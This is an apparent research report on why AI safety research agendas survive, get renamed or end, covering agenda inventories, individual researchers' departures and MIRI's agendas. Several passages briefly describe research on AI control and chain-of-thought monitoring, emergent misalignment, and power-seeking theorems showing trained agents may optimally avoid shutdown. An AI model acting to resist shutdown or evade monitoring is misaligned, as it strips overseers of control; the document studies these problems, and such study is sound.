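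Activation engineering is the clearest evidence that work can outlast the people who started it. None of the researchers listed under it in 2023 were among the twelve listed in 2025, when the agenda had 15 outputs. At EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open models and research tools, only one of the four people named in 2023, Nora Belrose, was among the six named in 2024. The compilers label these lists "some names", so someone missing from a later one may still have been working on the agenda, but activation engineering evidently didn't depend on the people best known for it in 2023.

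Redwood Research's control agenda spread to other organisations while its founders were still working on it. The 2024 inventory listed only Redwood and four of its researchers. The UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were added in 2025. The work would very likely continue if Redwood closed.

Conjecture is the exception among the larger entries. The company had private investors and an estimated 11 people working on AI that partly imitates human reasoning. It renamed the agenda "cognitive software" in 2024 and released no technical work publicly in 2025. The work may have stopped or continued in private, and outside observers often cannot tell which.

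### Renamed, omitted and reclassified

An estimated ten of the sixteen entries in the sample (about 63%) survived the two years to 2025. Four kept roughly the same heading: activation engineering, control, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda. Four more continued under other headings. Byrnes's work, for example, became "Brainlike-AGI Safety". The other two are the organisations that lost their headings. Matching by name would count only the first four and put survival at 25%.

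A heading can also stay the same while the people and work under it change. In 2023 the compilers named Alex Altair, Jacob Hilton and Thomas Kwa under "Understanding optimisation", which covered attempts to define and measure how strongly a system pushes towards a goal. The 2024 edition kept the heading but named three other people, and it listed Altair under a separate entry, "Altair agent foundations". He asked in a comment for the entry to be called Dovetail Research so that people searching for it could find it, and the compilers changed the name.

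Some entries disappeared because the compilers changed their categories. In 2025 Arb Research reorganised the list around types of solution and described the new agendas as "less charisma-based". A broader heading on how models change during training replaced the one for the research organisation Timaeus. Shard theory, whose heading had already changed to "descendants of" shard theory in 2024, no longer had one. Arb Research expect to change the categories again, so anyone following agendas across editions will have to match people and papers by hand.

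Other entries disappeared by mistake. Byrnes noticed that the 2024 edition had left out his agenda and posted a link to a recent summary of his work, and the compilers put the entry back. Someone who had stopped reading the forums, or was too shy to complain, would have stayed off the list. In 2025 Arb Research warned that leaving out a paper or researcher was "not strong negative evidence" about their relevance. This caveat matters most for Levoso and Hudson, who are classified as dormant only because their entries are missing.

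Automated searches make similar mistakes. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) initially left out some relevant papers because of faulty code and was later corrected. Arb Research found that its own automated searches systematically missed things, which is partly why it went through the links by hand.

### Lists of inactive work

In a companion post to the 2023 edition, the compilers used the heading "Graveyard" for ideas that seemed to be dead. The 2024 graveyard included the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, MIRI's agent foundations team, OpenAI's AGI Readiness team and the Alignment of Complex Systems thread. It also listed 14 people under "Old-school OpenAI", including the researchers Jan Leike and John Schulman. The 2025 graveyard included an agenda called Science of Evals and about half of Meta's AI research laboratory, FAIR.

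Some of the graveyard entries had only moved or changed names. The 2024 list included David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, but the same edition had an active entry for his laboratory at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The compilers also listed the name "OpenAI Superalignment Team" as inactive. When a commenter asked whether the team itself was gone, one of the compilers replied that its agenda was continuing under OpenAI's Alignment Science. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* also noted that some of MIRI's former agent foundations researchers were still working on alignment elsewhere.

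The separate list of agendas without public outputs has the same problem. In 2024 it included Anthropic's work on externalised reasoning oversight, in which a model writes out its reasoning so that people can check it for signs of danger. A year later "chain of thought monitoring", which also involves checking a model's written reasoning, had 17 outputs. The agendas are similar enough that the later work may have absorbed or revived Anthropic's, although neither of the two people named in 2023 was named in 2025.

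One-person projects are also less likely than institutions to have a well-documented ending. Former staff and journalists write about a well-known institute when it closes, but when one person's grant runs out, there may be nothing to cite except an old forum post. A count based only on the 2024 and 2025 graveyards would therefore make abandonment look mainly like an institutional problem, even though the one-person entries in the sample fared worst.

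### Had the agendas changed completely?

The lead compiler of the 2023 edition overstated the turnover when he remarked that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. Kosoy published the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018, and it was still active in 2023. The 2023 edition also described people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, as still working on reward learning, the problem of getting an AI system to infer what people want.

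The sample gives a rough estimate of how long agendas last. If 10 of 16 agendas survive for two years and the rate stays constant, about 31% will survive for five. If Leap and EleutherAI's interpretability work stopped in 2025, the two-year figure falls to 50% and the five-year figure to about 18%. At either rate, most of the agendas from 2018 would have ended by 2023, but a substantial minority would have survived. The true rate of loss is probably lower, because the sample deliberately includes many one-person entries.

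The arrival of new agendas can easily be mistaken for the loss of old ones, but only the loss bears on whether threads survive. Someone returning after five years might still think the field had changed completely, because most of the headings would be different and large new agendas would have appeared alongside the survivors. In 2025, for example, Arb Research added emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in many other ways. That agenda had 17 outputs that year, nearly three times as many as Kosoy's.

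### Who maintains the inventories

The inventories depend on a few people too. From 2016 to 2021, a pseudonymous author called Larks published a long annual review of AI safety research to help donors decide where to give. No new review appeared in 2022, and the 2023 compilers referred to "the late Larks reviews". Their inventory overlapped with those reviews, but it wasn't mainly for donors and it used different categories, so readers can't simply treat it as a continuation of the series.

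The 2023 compilers went unpaid because they failed to get retroactive funding, even though the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours came to use their list as a standard introduction. Manifund later recorded a $10,000 donation to partly fund the 2025 edition, and Coefficient Giving also paid for work on it. Compiling the list is getting harder as the field grows, and Arb Research expect that doing it by hand will eventually stop making sense.

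They have made a handover easier by publishing their data, code and thousands of candidate links. A successor could repeat the search, but would still have to decide which papers belong to the same agenda and whether an old agenda has ended or just changed its name. Arb Research tried using AI to update the categories from the papers, and found the results weren't very good.

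## Researchers' own accounts of leaving independent work

The inventories can show roughly when an agenda lost its only researcher, but seldom why. The best sources for the reasons are researchers' own posts about why they stopped. Few people write one, and someone whose work tapers off when a grant runs out has little reason to. The posts can therefore show how a research thread ends, but they can't be used to estimate how often threads end that way.

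### Richard Möhn's four years

In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Richard Möhn described his four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher while living in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and knew how to build good software. He started in 2016 as a research student, experimenting with interrupting agents that learn by trial and error. Then he took part-time work and wrote code he hoped would persuade alignment organisations to hire him, but he never got a job at one.

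Möhn's last three projects grew out of iterated amplification, a proposal for supervising AI on tasks that are too hard for one person to judge. A person breaks a question into parts, copies of an AI answer the parts, and a new AI learns to imitate the combined result. The process then repeats with the new AI. Möhn first improved another organisation's program for splitting up questions, then wrote his own. From June 2019 to February 2020 he studied what happens when the overseer makes mistakes, and ran experiments. That was his last substantial research, and he named nobody who had taken it over.

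An established alignment researcher had arranged nine months of funding for Möhn between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, so the total would have been about $45,000. He then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and one other charitable fund, and both rejected him. AI Safety Camp had accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and chosen his proposal for one of its teams, which might have given him the collaborators he lacked, but he couldn't find the money to support himself from March to May.

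These problems made each other worse, because funding gives researchers time to get the results and build the relationships that bring in more funding. Möhn's results weren't clearly good enough to persuade his funder to continue, and working from Kagoshima, he hadn't got to know people who could vouch for him. He thought his biggest mistake was trying to produce results and get hired from the beginning instead of spending 2016 to 2018 studying machine learning. In a later note, he also regretted jumping between areas, because he had to start each project from scratch.

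Möhn stopped his independent research when his money ran out. He told a commenter that with more money he would probably have carried on, especially with a collaborator. But the money ran out largely because his results were weak, and he wrote that research always left him doubting whether it was useful. He gave these reasons before he had a new job, which makes them more credible than an explanation constructed in hindsight.

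The following winter he coordinated applications for another AI Safety Camp. His profile on the LessWrong copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment* now mentions projects "we're sponsoring" through an organisation called Ashgro, so he may have returned to support other people's research. Someone surveying the field could reasonably count him as working in AI safety again, even though his amplification experiments stopped in early 2020.

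### Impact measures

Alex Turner ended two research threads well before joining a company. From spring 2018 to June 2022, he worked on impact measures, which penalise an AI for large side effects. Specifying everything people want from a robot that cleans a room is hard, and flagging and discouraging drastic actions seemed easier. Earlier researchers had measured impact as change in the state of the world, but Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, measured it as change in what the agent could go on to achieve.

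In simplified form, the agent's adjusted reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is:

R(s, a) − λ × average over *i* of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the reward for the task itself, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the score the agent could expect on a randomly generated goal *i* after the action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose pushing a crate into a corner earns the agent one point more than walking round it, but changes its expected scores on three random goals by 3, 0 and 3 points, while walking round the crate changes none of them. The average change from pushing is 2, so with λ = 1 the penalty outweighs the extra point and the agent will walk round the crate.

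Turner first tested the method in tiny grid worlds, where the agent had to reach a goal without doing things like trapping a crate or disabling its off-switch. A 2020 conference paper extended it to a larger and more chaotic game. The agent earned reward for destroying red dots and finishing the level, and it learned to leave fragile green patterns alone without an explicit penalty for damaging them.

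In autumn 2019 Turner also started to build a theory of power-seeking. It defined power as an agent's average ability to achieve many different goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from situation *s* onwards, and R(s) is the part it receives immediately. Later rewards count for less, by an amount set by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. Turner and his collaborators proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In many of these environments, that includes avoiding shutdown.

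Turner later had doubts about both threads. In October 2024 he wrote that the impact work had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He had expected powerful AI to come from agents trained in simulated games, but language models picked up many human concepts from text. A robot running on a language model might still break a vase by accident, but it would probably know that its owner didn't want broken vases. He thought the method might one day get AI agents to check with people before taking drastic actions, though asking them to might also work.

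He was more critical of the power-seeking papers because they treated reward as the agent's goal. He had come to think that training an agent with rewards needn't produce one that wants reward. The theorems remained valid, but they were less informative about trained systems than readers might assume. He sometimes fantasised about retracting the first paper.

His move to Google DeepMind can't have caused him to stop, because he dropped both threads in June 2022 and was at the company by November 2023. A better explanation is that he lost belief in the work. He didn't publish his doubts about these papers until 2024, but in early 2022, a few months before he stopped, he and Quintin Pope had found what they considered glaring problems in the classic arguments about AI risk.

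### Shard theory

Turner and Pope developed shard theory in response to those problems. They called the influences on an agent's behaviour that are triggered by particular situations "shards". For example, a person's concern for a friend tends to be strongest when the friend is in the room, because most of it developed in the friend's presence. If AI systems work like this, an AI might treat people well without having perfect values, provided its shards for caring about people are strong enough.

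Turner worked on shard theory from February to December 2022 and then switched to experiments. He wanted to have a concrete effect while AI was advancing quickly, and he was tired of arguing with people on LessWrong. Another researcher, Andrew Critch, had also persuaded him that readers would take the theory more seriously if he first used it to do something they couldn't. Turner still considered the theory broadly correct in 2024, so loss of faith in it was not why he stopped.

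Turner was well funded at the time. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Alexander Turner* records a $220,000 grant in January 2023 for a year of independent research on shard theory and interpretability. That is about $18,000 a month, nearly four times what Möhn had budgeted. The grantmakers justified the rate by the quality of his earlier research and what he could have earned in industry.

Turner and his collaborators found that a small maze-solving network had several goals triggered by different situations, as shard theory predicted. They could also make the agent ignore the cheese in a maze by subtracting a vector, a list of numbers, from the network's internal activity. They then used activation addition on a language model. They added the difference between the model's activity on the words "Love" and "Hate", which made the text more positive.

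Activation addition came directly out of an attempt to test shard theory, though the papers' titles suggest a looser connection. It inspired dozens of follow-up papers, and MATS's *Alex Turner* page describes steering vectors as a staple technique. Shard theory itself made less progress. Pope was still explaining it in a June 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, and in 2024 Turner hoped to supervise someone who would formalise it. Turner says he and Pope never got far into its most interesting parts because they had underestimated how much work it would take to explain the basics.

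Shard theory is probably best labeled "absorbed", although only its experimental side clearly survived. The move to experiments also took Turner away from the people most likely to argue about the theory. He no longer uses LessWrong much, so an objection posted there may go unanswered even though he still defends the theory.

### Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind

Turner's departure from Google DeepMind in 2026 comes closer to isolating the effects of turnover, because he didn't leave over his research. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he explained that he resigned after Google allowed the Pentagon to use its AI for any lawful government purpose, without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The OECD's incident database entry, *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), gives the same reason. He had no job when he wrote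 the essay and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. His case doesn't isolate those effects completely, since he had begun to wonder in February whether he could do better safety work elsewhere.

From November 2024 to September 2025, he had worked at the company on consistency training, which teaches a model to respond as if an irrelevant part of the prompt, such as a hint about which answer the user prefers, weren't there. Researchers can train the model to match either the answers or the internal activity it produces without the hint. Both methods made models including Gemini 2.5 Flash harder to mislead.

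Google DeepMind could assign someone else to this thread, which nobody could have done for Turner's independent work. It is too early to tell whether the company will. Even a long silence would be hard to interpret, because the project had reached a natural stopping point about seven months before news of the contract broke.

### Refine

Adam Shimi closed Refine, an incubator at Conjecture that aimed to produce theorists with radically different agendas of their own, but he stayed at the company. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, he argued that people who started alone would struggle to get any feedback, because the Alignment Forum offered little even to established researchers and newcomers usually didn't know anyone they could ask.

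Refine's first cohort had five participants. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published in November 2022, Shimi reported that two were pursuing their own ideas but had stayed fairly close to established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment. He scored this as zero out of five. Together, the participants had published about 25 Alignment Forum posts, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme.

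Shimi did not plan a second cohort. He had advertised on the usual websites and attracted similar people, and he thought he should have taught a detailed model of the alignment problem from the start. He had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it left the hardest question to the next generation and he already had his own ideas about how to tackle it. He went back to those ideas with Conjecture's epistemology team, which studied why alignment is hard and how to make progress on it.

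Refine was closed by decision, under this report's categories. It had missed its target, and its founder, Shimi, was still at Conjecture when it closed. The target was harsh for a single cohort, since agendas like Steven Byrnes's took years to develop. Shimi handed over part of the programme by sharing some of his ideas about how science progresses with the organisers of MATS, who planned to use them in a later programme. He thought the main thing MATS might not replace was Refine's outreach to people from very different backgrounds.

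### Steven Byrnes and steady funding

Byrnes began blogging about AI safety as a hobby in 2019, and in *My AGI safety research* (2025) he wrote that he was still working on essentially the same threat. He expects that someone will eventually build AI around a learning algorithm like the human brain's, which he considers more powerful than today's language models. The builders will have to choose a reward function, the rule that scores the AI's behaviour, and he wants them to have good research on which one to use.

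He has published reviews of his work for 2022, 2024 and 2025, but not 2023. In *My AGI safety research* (2024), he credited the researcher Beth Barnes and a donor lottery run by the Centre for Effective Altruism with getting him started on grants in 2021 and 2022. In a donor lottery, donors pool their money and a randomly chosen winner decides where it goes. Jed McCaleb and the Astera Institute have supported him since August 2022.

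Byrnes kept this support through a difficult change of direction. In 2024 he mostly studied the neuroscience of drives such as compassion, and published a sketch of how they might work. In 2025 he tried to apply this work to alignment, and found progress much slower. His two broad plans are to shape directly what the AI wants and to build something like human social instincts into its reward function. He thinks both have severe problems that may have no solution, but for 2026 he planned to keep trying, or to prove that nothing would work.

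Turner came to doubt the assumptions behind his questions, which may help explain why he changed topic while Byrnes, who doubts his own answers, continued. Someone who still thinks a problem matters has a reason to try another solution, if they can afford to. Byrnes's main assumption could also fail if language models reach human-level intelligence first. He conceded in 2025 that language models hadn't levelled off, and they have kept improving since.

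Byrnes also does much of the less visible work of maintaining the agenda. In 2024 he revised a 15-post introduction to it that he had written two years earlier. When people told him they couldn't cite forum posts, he turned the introduction into a 200-page document and put it on a preprint server. He completely rethought one draft after a coworker, Seth Herd, caught a mistake in it. He has also published part of his neuroscience to-do list for anyone who wants to take up a question he has dropped. A successor would therefore have more to work from than most, though nobody has yet had to take over the work.

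### Sorting the reasons

| Thread | When the author worked on it | What the author did next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification experiments (Möhn) | 2019–2020 | Looked for a software job | Money |
| Impact measures (Turner) | 2018–2022 | Changed topic | Doubts about the premise, published later |
| Power-seeking theory (Turner) | 2019–2022 | Changed topic | Doubts about the premise, published later |
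| Shard theory (Turner and Pope) | 2022 | Turner switched to experiments | Urgency and tiredness of arguing |
| Refine (Shimi) | 2022 | Other work at Conjecture | Missed target, better use of time |
| Brain-like AI (Byrnes) | 2019 onwards | Still working on it | None |

Only Möhn stopped his research and left the field at the same time. Turner and Shimi changed what they worked on even though they could have continued, so better retention in the field wouldn't have kept their earlier research going.

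Money was decisive only for Möhn, but it probably matters more often than this small group suggests. Turner, Shimi and Byrnes all had established support, whereas 17% of the fellows MATS followed up with after its 2024 extension had no paid position. A salary does not remove the risk either, since Abram Demski lost his post at MIRI.

Isolation made Möhn's money problems worse, because he had few people who could recommend him or correct his course. He later said that a patient mentor with time for a weekly call would have helped him most in 2016. Turner had the opposite problem, since too much argument wore him out. Byrnes has had both a coworker and readers who challenge his drafts, and he credits them with changing his mind several times. An independent researcher probably needs a few knowledgeable critics more than a large audience.

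None of them gave lack of access to AI models as a reason for stopping. Turner tested his impact measures in small simulated worlds, and his early steering experiments used models that anyone could download. Access mattered more for consistency training, because outsiders can't inspect Gemini's internal activity. They could still develop such a method on an open model, but they couldn't check whether it worked on Gemini.

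Urgency pushed Turner from theory towards experiments and made Shimi less willing to spend years training other people. A researcher who expects advanced AI soon may be right to drop a slow project, but the same reasoning discourages others from picking it up.

Loss of belief is the hardest reason to assess, because researchers can be wrong about their own ideas. A successor might have adapted impact measures to language-model agents, as Turner himself suggested. But many ideas deserve to be dropped. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) describes several small projects its writer tried while on sabbatical. He or she quickly gave up on the ones that failed and published mostly negative results from those that still seemed informative. This approach takes little time and saves other people from repeating the same attempts.

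### Is a company a better place to work?

Supporters of working at AI companies argue that researchers there can study the most capable models and influence what the company does with them. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has argued that people who earn trust inside a company can help decide safety questions.

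Turner's experience supports the first argument better than the second. He got to test his methods on Gemini, but he had little influence over the Pentagon contract. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, and Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but Turner had received no evaluation of it when Google signed the contract. This is a reason not to assume that insiders will influence high-stakes decisions, though one failed campaign over a military contract doesn't show that they can't influence how a company trains or tests its models.

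Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, makes a broader case against such moves in *What just happened?*. He argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped make AI more capable, and gradually erased the boundary between that work and their own. Around 2018, several of them had proposed ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. The most discussed was iterated amplification. Another was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person decide. In practice, Ngo writes, the researchers mostly worked on training models on human ratings of the models' answers, much as someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done.

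Ngo's best example is WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet. John Schulman, who led the work, argued that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers joined the project because they cared about alignment. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and one member of the team described ChatGPT to him as WebGPT without the web. ChatGPT's launch drew billions of dollars into AI.

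Ngo also criticises the argument that speeding up AI now leaves less room for a sudden jump later. He says people used it to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI, while assuming that something else would limit progress. If people find reasons to speed up every input, nothing is left to limit it. Their strongest fallback argument was that computing hardware is hard to produce quickly, but he thinks the huge sums now going into AI have weakened that argument too.

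Ngo's account is stronger on what people built than on their motives, which he partly reconstructs from memory and second-hand reports. It is also hard to know how much later a product like ChatGPT would have appeared without them. Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. His main complaint is that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend shouldn't have great power, and that the alignment community, himself included, failed to hold them to account. When Shimi published a post about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, Ngo downvoted it, and he now thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI.

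If Ngo is right, it is easy to overestimate how many research threads continue after researchers move to a company, because they keep publishing on alignment even though their original question may get little attention. Möhn was still running amplification experiments in early 2020, while by Ngo's account the engineering at OpenAI had already moved away from that theory. More money might have kept Möhn working, but he might still have had few colleagues on the same problem.

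Ngo now favours agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. He thinks earlier researchers valued it mainly as a way to build safe AI from scratch, and overlooked that they might use it to align the neural networks companies would build anyway.

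## Two agendas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI made agent foundations, the research that Ngo now favours, a main focus in 2013 and employed a team to work on it until the middle of 2024. In 2016 MIRI also started a second agenda, on aligning future systems that resemble the machine learning systems of that time, but this agenda faded much sooner. Both had the same employer and leaders, so institutional support can't fully explain how long a line of work lasts.

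### Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems

In August 2016 MIRI announced that it would devote about half of its research effort to the new agenda, Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems, led by Jessica Taylor. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, expected Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey to work on it with her. He named six people for agent foundations, including Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski, who was about to join the staff after finishing a PhD.

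Taylor and her co-authors listed eight problems.

| Problem | What the researchers wanted |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | An AI that notices when its training examples don't settle a new case, and asks |
| Robust human imitation | An AI that reliably does a task the way a person would |
| Informed oversight | A way for a person to judge an AI's actions when the AI knows more about them |
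| Generalisable environmental goals | An AI that pursues goals about the world, not about its own sensor readings |
| Conservative concepts | An AI that sticks to typical examples of what people asked for and avoids strange ones that technically qualify |
| Impact measures | A way to measure and limit large side effects |
| Mild optimisation | An AI that does a job well enough without pushing to extremes |
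| Averting instrumental incentives | An AI with no default reason to gain resources or resist shutdown |

Progress was slow. Taylor had some concrete ideas about inductive ambiguity, but came to think they were probably a dead end. The researchers came to understand many of the other problems slightly better, but still too vaguely to make further progress.

### Why the work stopped

Taylor's main explanation was that the problems were very hard. She and her colleagues had picked problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, but they had no strong intuition that a solution was within reach. With environmental goals, it wasn't clear that anyone could state the problem mathematically, so a theorist had no way to recognise a good answer. Agent foundations had clearer targets. For example, before anyone knew how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, researchers could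 guess that some method would get those probabilities right in the long run.

Taylor kept finding other things that felt better to work on. While officially leading the agenda, she helped with a paper in agent foundations, then tried to work out why Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about alignment, and later turned to strategy. She thought this was mostly the right choice, but conceded that it made the official account somewhat misleading. Anyone who estimated staffing from MIRI's 2016 plan would probably have greatly overestimated the work done on the agenda.

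MIRI's own scores fit her account. Soares forecast how much progress MIRI would make in each of five areas, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and MIRI later published the results beside the forecasts. It classed most of the machine learning agenda under error tolerance (limiting the damage from an AI's mistakes) and value specification (giving an AI the right goals). The table shows the figures from MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017).

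| Area | Forecast for 2016 | Result for 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Progress on error tolerance and value specification fell short of forecasts in 2016, while the three agent foundations areas met or beat theirs. The 2017 column is weaker evidence because Soares based it partly on how many hours researchers would spend on each area, and MIRI was moving more of its effort into private projects. He expected less public progress on most of agent foundations as well.

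Departures probably didn't end the agenda. When MIRI published those scores, Taylor, who led the agenda, was still there but had turned to working with Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat on a flaw in an idealised method of prediction. MIRI could have put someone else in charge, and had a new reason to do so because its senior staff now expected advanced AI sooner and therefore thought it more likely to resemble existing machine learning. That should have made the agenda more relevant, which suggests that it ended because of the research problems themselves.

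Other researchers later pursued at least four of the eight problems. Turner took up impact measures, and his power-seeking theorems are relevant to the last problem, although they don't remove an AI's reasons to avoid shutdown. Iterated amplification and debate address informed oversight. In 2020, Armstrong was still publishing on how AI systems behave in situations unlike their training data, a topic close to inductive ambiguity.

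Only Armstrong's work seems to continue that of the original group, and even that connection is loose. The others may have arrived at similar questions independently, since anyone who thinks about machine learning and safety for long is likely to ask how to limit side effects. Robust imitation partly became ordinary engineering, because language models are first trained to imitate human text. Sustained work on conservative concepts or mild optimisation is harder to find.

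### Logical induction

Agent foundations is easier to follow because it produced definite results. One of the best known is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It addresses a gap in ordinary probability theory, which unrealistically assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. For example, a computer that has calculated a million digits of π may still have to estimate the probability that some much later digit is a 7.

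Their solution resembles a betting market. On each day *n*, the market sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each mathematical statement φ. A contract on φ pays 1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so the price works as a probability. A separate process keeps publishing proofs. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell contracts based on the prices.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. These gains and losses come from valuing the trader's holdings each day under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the proofs published so far. The market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in reasonable (polynomial) time can exploit it.

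Suppose the market keeps pricing statements of the form "this digit of π is 7" at 0.30, although about one digit in ten is a 7. A simple trader can sell a contract on each statement. It collects 0.30 every time and pays out 1 about one time in ten, so it gains 0.20 per contract on average. It can limit its losses by keeping its stakes small and waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones. It can repeat this forever, so a market with those prices isn't a logical inductor. In a logical inductor, the price has to move towards 0.10 unless some fast program can predict the digits better.

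Garrabrant and his colleagues also showed how to build such a market. Their algorithm works through a list of all possible traders, caps what each can lose, and combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true, so that neither the combined trader nor any trader in it can get rich.

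Each trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. Without this requirement, a trader could buy at any price below 0.50 and sell at 0.50 or above, and no price would make it stop trading. The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, and its guarantees hold only eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes.

### What a successor would have to learn

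A good mathematician could learn all of this from the published proofs, but would find it harder to learn why the result matters to alignment. MIRI's researchers had long studied how an agent could trust a more capable successor, a subject they called Vingean reflection. In early versions of this work, an agent accepted a successor only if it could prove that the successor was safe. But a theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that its own proofs are always right. An agent that relied on proof could therefore fully trust only successors that reasoned more weakly than it did.

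Logical inductors partly avoid this problem because they come to expect their own future prices to be about right without having to prove it. By 2017 MIRI's researchers had replaced provability with probability and fixed points, the methods behind most of their progress on Vingean reflection. Logical induction may also be why Vingean reflection scored a 4 in 2016, when Soares had forecast a 1. A result on one question had helped with another that MIRI had made a low priority, which is a good argument for keeping related research together.

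Demski was still working out the implications of logical induction four years later. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he said that readers might take one of his essays for a mere explanation of logical induction, but that he thought it pointed to an important shift in perspective. More recently, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*, he has offered to supervise a project in which one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents progress by AI, and the question is when one should trust the other. Someone who had read only the 2016 proofs would be unlikely to start with that question. Naur made a similar point about programs, though a theorem stays true even while the people who take over the work are still learning to understand it.

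### Research that MIRI kept private

In 2017 MIRI began to put much of its effort into new directions that it didn't publish. It said the results might help people build advanced AI sooner, and that researchers would find it distracting to weigh that risk for every new finding. MIRI planned to keep the work private at least until late 2017 and then reconsider, but the secrecy lasted much longer.

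Soares later described the project he was most excited about as an attempt to find practical new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the training methods behind today's neural networks. In December 2020 he wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the problem was that progress was too slow, given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive.

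Some staff left MIRI, some moved to other experiments, and some stayed to try to rescue the project. Under this report's categories, the leadership decided to close the project, and a small attempt to revive it began immediately. The private directions had been MIRI's largest focus for several years. MIRI's annual spending had risen from $1.75 million in 2016 to slightly over $7.4 million in 2020. MIRI didn't say how much of that went to this work, and some of the 2020 money paid for moving staff during the pandemic.

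From this, outsiders could learn what MIRI had hoped to do and that it had gone too slowly, but not what the researchers had tried or where they got stuck. Soares's three explanations would call for different responses. Someone else should try again if MIRI had carried out a good idea badly, but not if the theory was wrong. Without the details, an outsider can't tell which explanation applies and may spend years repeating the same work.

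There is a case for secrecy when a project might speed up dangerous technology. That case weakens once the researchers have largely given up on the project, unless its parts are dangerous on their own. MIRI had also acknowledged in 2017 that writing up results often benefits researchers enough to justify the time it takes.

The agent foundations work that MIRI did publish in those years was much easier to continue. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames offered a new way to describe the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. Kosoy has continued to develop that kind of theory, and other people can read it, criticise it and decide whether to contribute.

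Demski felt somewhat burned out after the private work. His *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) describes an assumption at MIRI that "something would happen" if the researchers found something good enough, though he never knew what. He thought the lack of outside feedback had significantly slowed the research, but noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. He still thought some work should be secret, mainly research on dangerous capabilities, but he wanted to do his own more openly.

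### The end of the team at MIRI

By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their private project but had not settled on a replacement. They continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale. In 2023 they made policy and public communication their main priorities, because they thought that the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time and that governments might be persuaded to halt the most advanced AI development.

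In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it inside the organisation. As AI advanced, they had grown more pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results soon enough. MIRI praised the team's research, which it had funded for years.

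The leadership had considered keeping the team by changing what it worked on or by letting it become an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity receives donations for a group and handles its legal and financial affairs. Donors would have given money that MIRI could spend only on that group. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts, a forecasting project. MIRI decided against both options and didn't explain why in its announcement.

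The second option looks attractive in hindsight. The team could have stayed together, and MIRI's own donations could have gone elsewhere. It would also have suited MIRI's new strategy, because a halt to AI development would be much more useful if someone spent the extra time working out how to align AI. But MIRI was about to campaign to shut down the most advanced AI projects, and some funders who liked the mathematics might not have wanted to be associated with that. A separate organisation could also choose its own direction without depending on leaders who had stopped believing in its work.

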